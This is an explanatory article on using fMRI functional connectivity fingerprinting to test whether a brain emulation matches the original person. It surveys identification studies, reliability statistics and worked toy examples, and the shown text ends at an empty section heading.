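# Functional connectivity fingerprinting as a test of whether a brain emulation matches the person

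## What the check is for and what it would have to show

Functional connectivity fingerprinting is a way to tell people apart by their brain activity. A scanner records a person's brain for several minutes, and software works out which parts tend to become active together. The resulting pattern differs enough between people that researchers can often use it to identify one person in a large group. So far they have used the method on living people. In principle it could also be used to check a brain emulation, which is a computer model of one person's brain that reproduces its internal workings as well as its outward behavior. Researchers would scan the person beforehand, run the model, and compare the two patterns.

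Nobody has run this check, because no emulation of a human brain exists. The evidence on whether it could work comes from scans of living people, computer models much cruder than an emulation, and mathematical argument.

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *simulation* for a model that gives the same outputs as its target when given the same inputs, by whatever means. An *emulation* gives the same outputs because it carries out the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The distinction goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The report's example of a simulation is a language model that has learned from someone's diary, which may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds too little information to determine the state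 of the writer's brain, so if the model is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, use weather forecasting to draw a similar contrast. A forecaster can extrapolate from the temperature and rainfall of previous days or model atmospheric currents in detail. Both methods may well give the same forecast for tomorrow, but they expect the model that includes more of the mechanism to predict better in conditions it wasn't tuned for.

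Zanichelli and colleagues list the minimum properties a model needs to count as an emulation. They separately define faithfulness as how well the model's predictions match a biological reference, so a model can count as an emulation and still be a poor one. Fingerprinting might be a way to measure faithfulness, or part of it. How much biology a faithful emulation needs is still an open question. Neurons and their wiring might be enough, or the model might also need to include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells, or individual molecules.

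The field is a long way from having to answer this for humans. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the roundworm *C. elegans* with a simulated body reproduce some basic behaviors. Researchers have a full wiring diagram of the fruit fly brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, and one whole-brain model built on that diagram got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Human work is at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see single synapses (the contacts between neurons) is about a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole, and its first release included only 104 fully proofread cells out of some 16,000. Supercomputers have run networks of 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has, but the wiring came from brain scans far too coarse to show a synapse. In a May 2026 article for the Allen Institute,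 Ed Muir wrote that human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly. When neurons in a region become more active, oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the change.

To make a fingerprint from a scan, researchers first use a standard map, or atlas, to divide the brain into a few hundred areas called *regions*. They average the signal inside each region, which gives one wavering line per region for the length of the scan. For each pair of regions, they then compute how closely the two lines move together, usually as a correlation, which runs from 1 (the lines rise and fall in step) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). That number is the pair's *functional connectivity*, or *connection* for short. A connection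 in this sense need not be a physical link, because two regions can move together when a third one drives them both.

A person's *connectivity profile* is the full list of numbers, one for each pair of regions. With 300 regions, that is 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 numbers. *Fingerprinting* means matching a profile to the person it came from, as Emily Finn and colleagues did with a group of volunteers in 2015.

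Functional connectivity measured with fMRI is very coarse, because a region contains millions of neurons and the blood signal trails their activity by seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues give fMRI little space because it cannot resolve single neurons, so it cannot supply the detail needed to build an emulation. Checking an emulation is a different task, and for a human brain there are few alternatives to fMRI. Electrodes resolve single neurons, but one study they describe, which used high-density probes during brain surgery, recorded at most about 100 neurons at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes. An fMRI scanner covers the whole brain of a healthy volunteer, who can be scanned again a month later.

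The order of events matters too. Mapping a brain synapse by synapse destroys it, because technicians have to fix the tissue chemically after death and cut it into extremely thin slices. On that route the person and the emulation never exist side by side, and anyone who wants to compare them needs recordings from before. Those recordings are the *baseline*. (Some researchers pursue a "digital twin" instead. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, Ruohan Zhang describes this as a model that stays connected through data to a living person's brain. There the original remains available, and one could repeat the comparison for years.)

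### Why asking the emulation is not enough

The obvious way to check a copy of a person is to talk to it. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) proposed doing this with a variant of the Turing test. The original mind questions the copy over a text-only link, so that unusual hardware doesn't bias the examiner, and asks about things only the original would know, such as personal preferences, passwords and other secrets, and recent dreams. In another version, a third party questions both minds and looks for any difference in their answers. Yampolskiy intends the test to be run immediately after copying, before the copy learns anything new. He warns against giving weight to questions about the body, because a human and a robot may give different answers when asked if they are hungry.

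This test is better than it may look, because most people leave no written record of their dreams, so the language model with the diary would probably fail. But the examiner is the original, who is gone after a destructive scan, and answers written down in advance can cover only some of the questions. The questions also rely heavily on memory, which may be the part of a person most likely to survive copying.

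Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that a copy of the brain's wiring alone might lack traits that people regard as central to themselves, such as being energetic or calm. A wiring diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the other neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond and can silence or activate a whole circuit. Drugs that act on these chemicals alter people's moods, probably without altering the wiring. Long-term memories may depend more on the wiring itself. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies and brains for possible revival. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly in which neurons connect and how strongly, though this is expert opinion from a field with a stake in the answer.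 If they and Mandelbaum are both right, a copy that reproduced the wiring but not the neuromodulators could have the person's long-term memories and a different temperament.

A wider range of behavioral tests would catch some of this, and friends would presumably notice the sloth. But behavioral tests miss situations that nobody thinks to stage, and two systems that give the same answer to every question in a test can still differ on the next one. An emulation is supposed to match the person in those situations too, because its workings are the same, so people want a way to examine the workings.

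An emulation's claim to be the same person is weak evidence that it is. One practitioner wrote that "Identity is as identity does", and explained that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. Someone with philosophical reservations would more likely be dismayed to learn that they were an emulation. So a perfect copy of a skeptic might deny being the skeptic, and a botched copy of an enthusiast could easily keep that one opinion among thousands and lose something else. Testimony is evidence to the extent that it would be different if the copying had gone wrong. Here it would mostly repeat what the person already believed, and the people who sign up for emulation will tend to be believers.

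### Tests of dynamics beside tests of behavior

Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation for Substrate-Independent Minds, want tests of both kinds. They assume that emulation is possible and ask how to choose among the many ways of building an emulation. Every choice trades accuracy against cost. If the software that traces the wiring misses synapses, the emulation could lose memories, as in amnesia. If the simulation's time steps are too large, its neurons fire in artificial unison. Small errors may add up, and nobody can say in advance which ones matter, so builders need tests to guide them. Linssen and Koene define *fidelity* as how closely the emulation's characteristics correspond to those of the real person.

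Linssen and Koene's tests of network dynamics measure the activity of the model's neurons directly. They cover the overall level of firing, the distribution of intervals between spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send), correlations between the spike counts of different neurons, the main patterns in the whole table of these correlations, recurring sequences of spikes, synchrony, and the network's response to outside stimuli. Linssen and Koene want many such measures because there is no simple way to compare two systems with so many parts.

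The correlation tests use much the same arithmetic as functional connectivity fingerprinting, but they apply it to spikes from single neurons rather than the blood signal of whole regions. They have no reference data from the individual, because nobody can record the spikes of a living person's entire brain. An fMRI profile is cruder, but a living person can provide one, and that is the best argument for adding it to the test battery.

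To test behavior, they draw on standard psychological assessments, including mazes, memory tasks, vocabulary, story retelling, card sorting to measure mental flexibility, and tests of manual dexterity and social understanding. They would add personal items, such as recalling particular memories and taking aptitude tests in the person's own line of work. The aim is to match the person, not to score highly, so if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

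They conclude that even a comprehensive battery of tests is a necessary but not sufficient criterion. No agreed set of tests exists at either level. It is unclear which tests are indispensable, which overlap, and what score would be adequate, and researchers generally cannot yet tell what a pattern of spikes means. The choice of tests also depends in part on which sources of information a person tends to trust. Since dozens of tests together would not be proof, a single test based on a scan would not be either.

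Linssen and Koene themselves give a reason to doubt the "necessary" half of that verdict. They expect that personality, needs, desires and goals could all shift when someone leaves a biological body, so an emulation might fail a personality test even if the copying had gone perfectly. They recommend giving the first battery of tests directly after the upload, under well-defined conditions, so that the results reflect the new substrate before the new existence has had time to change the person. Their argument rests on plausibility, since nobody has ever been uploaded, but the advice seems sound and applies equally to a scan. It will not remove the problem altogether, because waking up without a body might alter someone's state of mind within minutes, and connectivity profiles vary to some extent with state of mind.

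### Same character, same person

Mandelbaum distinguishes the question of whether a copy of someone's wiring would reproduce their personality, character and intelligence from the question of whether a copy that did so would *be* that person.

A scan might provide evidence about whether character has survived, but it cannot settle whether the person has, and the survey of practitioners makes the reason fairly clear. McKenzie and colleagues asked respondents whether an emulation "done optimally" would amount to revival, with continuity of experience. Of the 22 respondents, 16 at least leaned toward yes, five at least leaned toward no, and one was unsure. Philosophers split more evenly over a related case, the teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a traveler and assembles a duplicate elsewhere. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1% counted this as death and 35.2%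 as survival. The practitioners disagreed even though the copy was stipulated to be as good as possible, so measuring the copy better would give them no new evidence on the question.

Sameness of character is a looser notion and easier to work with. It covers temperament, abilities and values, meaning what someone cares about and what they would refuse to do. It comes in degrees and allows for some change, since people's personalities shift over a lifetime. It would be reasonable to require that an emulation tested straight after uploading differ from the person no more than the person ordinarily differs from one month to the next.

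### Three claims

For fingerprinting to serve as a check on character in this sense, three things have to be true.

1. **Profiles identify people.** Someone's profile has to resemble their own earlier profiles more than it resembles anyone else's, through changes of mood and over whatever time separates the baseline from the emulation. Scans of living people can test this directly.
2. **An emulation can yield a comparable profile.** An emulation has no blood. Linssen and Koene even mention the regulation of local blood flow as a process whose effects on behavior may be very hard to detect, which makes it a natural thing for builders to leave out, and fMRI depends on it. Some further calculation would have to turn simulated neural activity into the signal that a scanner would have recorded, without blurring the individual pattern or inventing one. The evidence here comes from existing computer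 models of brains.
3. **Changes that matter alter the profile.** If someone's values could shift while the profile stayed where it was, a match would offer little reassurance about values. Scans of people who have changed bear on this, and so does the mathematics of how many different networks can produce the same correlations. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that passive recordings often fail to fix a model's parameters, and they call for experiments that disturb the system and watch how it responds.

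Success at identifying people does not show that a connectivity profile reflects changes in them, and may even be evidence that it doesn't. An ordinary fingerprint works because it stays the same for life, even when its owner's opinions change. If connectivity profiles identify people mainly by lasting features of their brains, such as the layout of the wiring, an emulation with the right wiring but altered values could closely match its baseline.

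## Computing a connectivity profile and finding its owner

The best tested of fingerprinting's three requirements is that connectivity profiles identify people. Researchers have run thousands of scans of living volunteers through much the same procedure, and the basic version uses no mathematics beyond correlation.

### From a recording to a profile

Every recording needs cleaning first, because breathing, heartbeats and small head movements disturb the signal. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, used recordings from which software had already removed patterns typical of noise. They also subtracted the signal averaged over the whole cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) and discarded any image in which the head had moved by 0.39 mm or more. Other laboratories clean differently, and the choice of cleaning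 method and atlas affects how often the matching succeeds. *Using fingerprinting as a testbed for strategies to improve reproducibility* treats the success rate as a way to compare cleaning methods. Anyone checking an emulation would want to clean its signal the same way as the person's baseline, except for steps that don't make sense for an emulation, such as those that deal with head movement.

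The scanner records the brain as a grid of small cubes, or voxels. Write xᵢ(t) for the average of region *i*'s voxels at time *t*. The correlation between regions *i* and *j* is then:

rᵢⱼ = Σ (xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ)(xⱼ(t) − x̄ⱼ) / √[Σ (xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ)² × Σ (xⱼ(t) − x̄ⱼ)²]

Here x̄ᵢ is the region's average over the whole scan, and the sums run over all the images. The numerator grows when both regions are above their averages at the same moments, or both below. The denominator cancels out the size of the fluctuations, so a region with large ones has no advantage over a quiet one. Emily Finn, writing in The Conversation, compares two regions to two musicians. Only how well they keep time with each other matters, not how loudly either one plays.

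With *n* regions, this gives an n × n table of correlations. The diagonal is useless because every region correlates perfectly with itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half. The remaining n(n − 1)/2 values, listed in a fixed order, are the profile. Many researchers, including Byrge and Kennedy, first replace each *r* with ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], the Fisher transform. It stretches the ends of the scale, where correlations bunch up, so 0.90 and 0.95 become 1.47 and 1.83, while values near zero hardly change.

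### A toy case

In a simple example, an atlas has four regions, A to D, which gives six connections. Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a stored profile, and a new recording is unlabeled.

| | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D | Correlation with new profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Cleo | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
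| New profile | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |

To find the owner, we correlate the new list of six numbers with each stored list. The formula is the same as before, except that the sums run over connections instead of moments in time. Ana's list gives the highest correlation, so we assign the new profile to Ana. Four of her six connections have shifted by 0.1 since her first scan, but the overall pattern of high and low values has stayed the same.

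This procedure always produces a name. If Ana's stored profile were missing, the procedure would match her new one to Ben at 0.71 without flagging the mistake. Picking a profile's owner from many candidates is called *identification*, and it assumes that the owner is one of them.

The correlation also ignores the overall level and spread of the values. Halving every value in the new profile leaves its correlation with Ana's stored profile at 0.95. An emulation in which every pair of regions was half as synchronized as in the original brain would therefore match as well as one with the correct strengths.

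### Identifying 126 people

Finn, Xilin Shen and colleagues ran this procedure in 2015 on 126 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American collection of brain scans that other researchers can download. Each volunteer had six scans. They rested during two of them and did a different task in each of the other four, which were holding items in memory, listening to a story and doing arithmetic, looking at emotional faces, and moving parts of their body. The atlas had 268 regions, which makes 35,778 connections. The researchers took one person's profile from one scan, compared it with all 126 profiles from another, and picked the closest. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

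When both scans were resting scans, the method found the right person 93% to 94% of the time, according to Scientific American's *“Brainprints” Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd*. When one or both were task scans, accuracy fell to between 54% and 87%, depending on the pair. Finn summed this up by saying that scans of one brain doing two different things look more alike than scans of two brains doing the same thing. That may well be true on average, but in the worst pairing nearly half of the profiles matched somebody else's more closely, so accuracy clearly depends on what people are doing in the scanner.

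The researchers then repeated the matching with parts of the profile. Using only the frontoparietal network, a set of regions toward the front and upper back of the brain that help control attention, worked better than using the whole brain. It identified 98% to 99% of people at rest and 80% to 90% in most other comparisons. The same network was the most useful for predicting scores on a reasoning test. Byrge and Kennedy offer a likely reason why using fewer connections improved the matching. Some connections carry mostly noise, particularly those involving regions near the sinuses, where the scanner's signal is poor, and a correlation over the full list gives them the same weight as the informative ones.

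A year before Finn's group, Miranda-Dominguez, Mills and colleagues (2014) told people apart by a different calculation in *Connectotyping*. They predicted each region's activity at a given moment from a weighted sum of the activity of all the other regions, instead of correlating regions pair by pair. They fitted the weights separately for each person and called the result a "connectotype". Because all the regions enter the sum together, the weights can partly separate a direct relation between two regions from one that exists only because a third region drives both, which a plain correlation cannot do.

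The researchers tested whether one person's weights could predict fresh data. In 27 adults, the predicted and measured signals correlated at about 0.84 when the weights came from the same person. With somebody else's weights they still correlated at about 0.62, so a good deal of what the model captured was common to everyone. Five of the volunteers had a second scan a week later, and the method told all five apart. This was not a demanding test, because it involved only five people and the researchers used part of each second scan to tune the model. The method also worked, though less sharply, in 11 macaques under anesthesia, whose profiles presumably depended little on what they were thinking about. It still worked when the researchers redrew the regions to follow the folds of each volunteer's own brain, which is evidence that it doesn't only pick up differences in brain shape.

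### Scoring the gap

A correct identification doesn't show how close the contest was. Amico and Goñi (2018), in *The quest for identifiability in human functional connectomes*, proposed a score that does, at least for a group as a whole. Scan everyone twice, and correlate every first profile with every second one. Suppose Ben and Cleo also come back, and the results look like this:

| | Ana, first scan | Ben, first scan | Cleo, first scan |
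|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, second scan | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Ben, second scan | 0.24 | 0.96 | −0.45 |
| Cleo, second scan | 0.47 | −0.45 | 0.96 |

The values on the diagonal compare people with themselves. Their mean is the group's average *self-similarity*, which Amico and Goñi write as I_self. The mean of all the other values is I_others. The identifiability score is the difference between the two, multiplied by 100:

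I_diff = (I_self − I_others) × 100

In the toy case, I_self is a little over 0.95 and I_others a little over 0.14, so the score is about 81. Real brains are much more alike. In *The Healthy Brain Network Serial Scanning Initiative*, profiles of the same person from different sessions correlated at 0.599 on average and profiles of different people at 0.445, which gives a score of about 15. The score has critics. Because the score is built from averages, a group can have a high score and still contain people whom the method regularly confuses.

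Amico and Goñi's larger aim was to raise the score by filtering the profiles. They used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds a series of patterns, or components, in a set of profiles and rebuilds each profile as a sum of them, with its own weights. The first component accounts for as much of the variation as any single pattern can, the next for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Using as many components as there are profiles reproduces the originals exactly. With fewer, some information is lost, and Amico and Goñi expected this to help because they thought the leading components would mostly carry what people have in common, later ones what distinguishes them, and the last ones noise.

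They tried this on 100 unrelated people from the Human Connectome Project, repeatedly drawing 80 of them with two profiles each and rebuilding the 160 profiles from different numbers of components. The score peaked at 80 components for resting scans and at 70 for a movement task. Identification between resting scans from different days rose from 94% to 98% in one direction and from 93% to 97% in the other. The patterns found in the first day's scans also improved self-similarity for every person in the second day's scans, though both sets of scans came from the same people. With filtering, 200 images per scan gave a higher score than 1,200 images without it.

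The filter has a drawback for checking an emulation, because it can only rebuild a profile from patterns that occur in the group of people who supplied the components. If an emulation had an abnormality that no living person has, much of it could fall outside those patterns, and the filter would delete that part before the comparison. Amico and Goñi also chose the number of components that made each person's two scans as similar as possible relative to other people's, so the filter tended to remove variation within a person along with the noise. That is reasonable for identifying whose scan it is, but some of the discarded variation may be what a test needs to detect if the aim is to find out whether someone has changed.

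### Forty connections out of 64,620

Byrge and Kennedy tested how much of a connectivity profile is needed to identify its owner. They used 3,333 resting scans of 835 people, again from the Human Connectome Project, and an atlas of 360 regions, which gives 64,620 connections. They split the people into two halves and, in one half, ranked the connections by how much each varied between people relative to how much it varied between scans of the same person. They used this ranking to choose which connections to keep in the other half, which had 414 people and 1,652 scans, and then matched each scan to its nearest neighbor among the other scans in that half.

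Identification was nearly perfect with only the 40 most distinctive connections, less than a tenth of one percent of the profile. With most of the other atlases tested, 40 to 60 connections were enough. The result also held when matches were allowed only between scans from different days, and it was similar in a separate set of 48 people, both at rest and watching videos.

Many connections besides those 40 can help identify a person. With detailed atlases, Byrge and Kennedy could discard the most distinctive 15% of connections and still match people using the rest. They could also exclude the top quarter and get above 98% accuracy from a few hundred of the remaining connections. When they chose 323 connections at random, half a percent of the total, average accuracy was again above 98%. Accuracy also stayed high when they removed whole networks one at a time, including the frontoparietal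 network. Almost every connection (99.98%) varied more between people than within them. The typical connection did so only modestly, by a factor of about 1.45, but a few hundred of them together are enough to tell people apart.

This redundancy helps identify people but makes fingerprinting a weaker check on an emulation. If any few hundred connections are enough to identify a person, the other 64,000 could be wrong and the emulation would still match the right person. Byrge and Kennedy point out that they don't know whether the connections that best distinguish people have anything to do with how people behave.

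They left connections out, however, whereas a faulty emulation would have wrong values in them, and the effect depends on what those values are. If 80% of an emulation's connections took values unrelated to anyone's, its correlations with real people's profiles would fall to about a fifth of their usual size. Based on the averages from the Serial Scanning Initiative, its correlation with the person's baseline would fall from 0.60 to about 0.12, and its correlation with other people's profiles from about 0.45 to 0.09. The right person would still tend to have the highest correlation, but anybody who looked at the score would see that something had gone badly wrong.

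Now suppose that those 80% took the population average instead. This fault is more plausible because builders who lack data on part of a brain might well fill the gap with typical values. We can work out the effect with a simple model in which the variation in a profile has three independent parts: 44.5% common to everyone, 15.4% lasting and particular to the person, and 40.1% that changes from scan to scan. These shares reproduce the two averages, 0.599 and 0.445. In this model, the mostly generic emulation correlates with the person's baseline at 0.64 and with other people's at 0.60. A genuine second scan of the person correlates with the person's baseline at only 0.60.

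So an emulation that had lost four fifths of the individual detail would resemble the person's baseline more closely than the person's own second scan would, and it would still match the right person best. This happens because population averages contain no scan-to-scan noise, which would otherwise lower the correlation. The calculation treats all connections alike, although real ones differ, and nobody has tried it on an actual model of a brain. Still, it suggests subtracting the population average from both profiles before correlating them. On the same assumptions, the person's second scan then scores 0.28 and the emulation 0.12.

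### Local activity and other measures of distance

Other features of an fMRI recording also identify people. Larabi, Gell and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially localized fMRI metrics as predictive and highly distinct state-independent fingerprints*, compared connectivity profiles with three measures of activity within each region. The first, regional homogeneity, is how closely the signals from a region's voxels rise and fall together. The second is the strength of the region's slow fluctuations, and the third is that strength as a share of the region's fluctuations at all frequencies. Each gives one number per region, so a fingerprint from their 264 small spherical regions has 264 numbers, compared with 34,716 for the connections.

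The data came from 399 unrelated people in the Human Connectome Project, with two resting scans and seven task scans each. Between the two resting scans, all four kinds of fingerprint identified everyone. The differences appeared when at least one of the scans involved a task:

| Fingerprint | Rest to rest | Pairs that include a task (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Regional homogeneity | 100% | 100% |
| Strength of slow fluctuations | 100% | 96% |
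| Relative strength of slow fluctuations | 100% | 92% |
| Functional connectivity | 100% | 84% |

Larabi and colleagues suggest that what someone is doing affects synchrony within a region less than it affects connectivity between distant regions. Some of the gap comes from how the connectivity profile was represented, since its accuracy on the harder pairs rose from 84% to 99% when they used principal components to compress it to 264 numbers. The ranking also depends on the atlas. With a common atlas of 300 larger regions, connectivity was the most accurate of the four measures between resting scans, at 98%. On pairs that included a task, regional homogeneity fell to 62% and connectivity to 51%. The perfect scores come from one atlas applied to one set of recordings.

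They also ran a test closer to what an emulation would face, in which the software could reject every candidate. They trained a classifier on pairs of resting scans to judge whether two fingerprints came from the same person. The local measures did well, but connectivity did badly, even though the same kind of profile had identified all 399 people at rest in the earlier test. When the classifier had only the correlation between two connectivity profiles, it accepted almost no pairs, correct or incorrect. When it had the difference at each connection, it accepted many of both.

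The local fingerprints may come partly from blood vessels. In another 450 people, Larabi and colleagues compared ordinary resting scans with scans taken during breath-holding, which raises carbon dioxide in the blood and changes blood flow throughout the brain. The strength of slow fluctuations still identified 99% of people, regional homogeneity 87% and connectivity 72%. They take this as a sign that blood vessels contribute to all of these fingerprints, especially the strength of fluctuations, though the experiment cannot measure how much. An emulation may have no blood vessels, so a fingerprint that works better on living people could easily work worse on an emulation.

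Newer ways to measure the distance between two profiles address some of the weaknesses of plain correlation. One is to give more weight to the more informative parts of the fingerprint, as Larabi and colleagues did for regional homogeneity by searching for the weights that most widened the gap between the right person and the runner-up. Another is to compare the two tables of correlations as wholes, using the geodesic distance. For tables P and Q it is √(Σ ln² λₖ), where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of P⁻¹Q. These are the factors by which activity grows or shrinks, along certain combinations of regions, in going from one table to the other. With just two regions, a change in their correlation from 0 to 0.1 is a distance of 0.14, while a change from 0.85 to 0.95 is a distance of 1.10. That seems right, because in the second case the part of the activity that the two regions do *not* share has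 shrunk to a third of what it was. The geodesic distance would also distinguish the person from the emulation with every connection at half strength, which plain correlation scores as a perfect match. But if a recording contains no more usable images than the atlas has regions, some of the eigenvalues are zero and the distance is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the tables slightly or scan the person for longer. A third option, distance correlation, changes how the connections are computed so that they can capture nonlinear relations between regions, but Larabi and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested how well it identifies people.

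## Recording a baseline good enough to compare against

If making the emulation destroys the brain, researchers have to decide in advance how much to record. Ten minutes in a scanner is usually enough to identify one person in a large group. Testing whether the person has changed takes far more scanning time, because it requires a precise estimate of their usual connectivity profile and of how much they normally vary from it.

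### How far to trust one connection

Suppose that one of Ana's connections measures 0.4 in January and 0.6 in March. Her brain may have changed, she may have been sleepy on one of the two days, or the difference may be noise. *Reliability* is the share of a measurement's variation that comes from lasting differences between people, as opposed to noise and passing states. Researchers usually express it as the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

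ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between scans of the same person)

If people's long-run averages for a connection have a standard deviation of 0.10, and repeated scans of one person scatter around that person's average with a standard deviation of 0.16, the ICC is 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.16²), or 0.28. In practice nobody knows these variances, so researchers estimate them from *k* scans of each of *n* people. Shearer, Eilbott and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing reliability-based measures of functional connectivity between movie and rest*, use a common version of the estimate:

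ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / [MS_R + (k − 1) MS_E + k (MS_C − MS_E) / n]

Each MS is a mean square, a standard measure of spread. MS_R measures how much people's averages differ, MS_C measures how much session averages differ, and MS_E measures the remaining variation. The last term lowers the ICC when everybody's values shift together from one session to the next.

Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2019), in *A decade of test-retest reliability of functional connectivity*, pooled 25 studies and found an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.29 for single connections, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.36. By convention, an ICC under 0.40 is poor. But Tozzi, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Test-retest reliability of the human functional connectome over consecutive days*, found good to excellent reliability in a small part of the connectivity profile, especially in connections among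 frontal, temporal and parietal regions.

In the studies that Noble and colleagues reviewed, reliability tended to be higher for strong connections within a single network, for people who were awake with their eyes open, for longer recordings and for shorter gaps between scans. It was also higher when researchers did *not* correct for artifacts, probably because some artifacts are reliable too. Someone who fidgets in one scan, for example, tends to fidget in the next. This kind of reliability is misleading when checking an emulation. Because the emulation has no head to move, it would match a badly cleaned baseline less well than it should.

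The ICC is also an awkward guide here because it depends on how much people differ from each other. If a connection has the same value in everyone, the variance between people is zero and so is the ICC, however precisely the scanner measures that connection. Yet an emulation that got the connection wrong would be badly broken. A baseline needs to establish how much the measurements vary between scans of this one person, which requires scanning that person repeatedly.

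Unreliable values can still identify people because their errors largely cancel across many connections. If we subtract the population average from every profile, and each connection has an ICC of 0.29 and varies independently of the rest, two scans of one person correlate at 0.29 on average and scans of two different people at zero. With 10 connections, chance moves these correlations by about 0.3 in either direction, so matching is close to guesswork. With 400 connections, chance moves them by only about 0.05, so the right person scores around 0.29 while the best-matching stranger out of 400 typically scores about 0.15. Real connections vary together a good deal, so identification takes more of them than this calculation suggests, but the calculation still fits Byrge and Kennedy's finding that a few hundred randomly chosen connections identify nearly everyone.

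None of this makes the measurement of any single connection more reliable. To do that, researchers have to average several scans. If one scan has reliability R, and the errors in different scans are independent, the average of *m* scans has reliability mR / [1 + (m − 1)R]. Starting from 0.29, four scans give 0.62, ten give 0.80, and it takes 22 to reach 0.90. Determining which connections have changed therefore takes hours of recording, even though minutes are enough to identify whose profile it is.

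### Minutes and head movement

Horien, Noble and colleagues (2018), in *Considering factors affecting the connectome-based identification process*, measured how quickly identification improves with scan length. They took resting scans from the Human Connectome Project, separated people who moved less than an average of 0.1 mm between images from those who moved more, and compared groups of 216 after shortening the recordings. They used only connections from frontal and parietal networks.

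| Minutes used | Identified, low movement | Identified, high movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 3 | 70% | 54% |
| 4 | 78% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Full scan (about 14) | 91% | 85% |

According to a curve fitted to these results, accuracy reaches 99% of its maximum after 10.3 minutes of scanning in the still group and 14.4 minutes in the restless group. Restless people are harder to identify even after the longer scan.

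Scan length mattered more than the number of images, so a faster scanner is no substitute for a longer session. When Horien and colleagues kept only every tenth image from the low-movement scans, they still identified 87% of people, compared with 89% when they kept every second one. This is probably because the blood signal changes slowly, so images taken in quick succession mostly repeat each other.

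These were high-quality scans of young adults. The study mentioned earlier that compares cleaning methods by success rate used five smaller collections of scans, each five to eight minutes long, from people ranging from children to adults. With the same 268-region atlas that Finn's group used, the success rate was between 42% and 77%, depending on the collection. With only half a minute of data, it was 5% to 21%. An atlas of 1,000 regions raised the full-length results to between 68% and 94%, so some of the shortfall came from the analysis and not the scans. Longer scans also help researchers predict people's traits, which a later section discusses.

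### Hours in the scanner

Identification levels off after 10 to 15 minutes of scanning, but the profile keeps getting more accurate for much longer. In *Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain*, Laumann, Gordon and colleagues (2015) analyzed 14 hours of resting scans from one person, recorded in 84 sessions over more than a year for the MyConnectome project. They split the sessions into halves, whose profiles correlated at 0.99, and then compared profiles from smaller amounts of data in one half with the profile from all of the other. The correlation was 0.82 with nine minutes of data, 0.92 with 27 minutes, and 0.97 with 90 minutes.

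The curve is r = 1/√(1 + c/T), where T is the recording time. Setting c to 4.4 minutes reproduces the figure for nine minutes and predicts 0.93 and 0.98 for the longer recordings, very close to the measured values.

We can use these figures to estimate the highest score an emulation could get. When two recordings of the same brain have independent errors, their expected correlation is the product of each one's correlation with the true profile. Two nine-minute recordings should correlate at about 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67. A nine-minute recording and a 90-minute one should reach 0.80, and two 90-minute ones 0.94. So a flawless emulation would score only 0.67 if researchers recorded it and the person for nine minutes each, and they could easily miss a real fault by mistaking its effect for recording error. The constants come from one person's brain and will differ for others.

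Spreading the minutes over many days doesn't reduce accuracy. Laumann and colleagues found that just over a minute from each of eight sessions matched the other half of the data at least as well as nine minutes from a single session. They also found that this person's connections varied most from day to day in regions for vision, touch and movement, whereas differences between people are largest in regions for attention and control. This helps a check on character, because the parts of the profile that distinguish people are relatively steady.

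*Precision functional mapping of individual human brains* (Gordon, Laumann and colleagues, 2017) did something similar with ten volunteers, known as the Midnight Scan Club. Each gave five hours of resting scans and six hours of task scans, always starting at midnight, which kept the time of day constant and made the scanner cheaper. On average, 30 minutes of low-movement data correlated above 0.85 with a separate 70 minutes from the same person. That average excludes one volunteer whose recordings were much less reliable than the others'. This volunteer reported falling asleep repeatedly and often had both eyes closed for long stretches. Extra hours of scanning do little to make up for sleep, so whoever records a baseline should watch the person's eyes.

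### Rest, tasks and films

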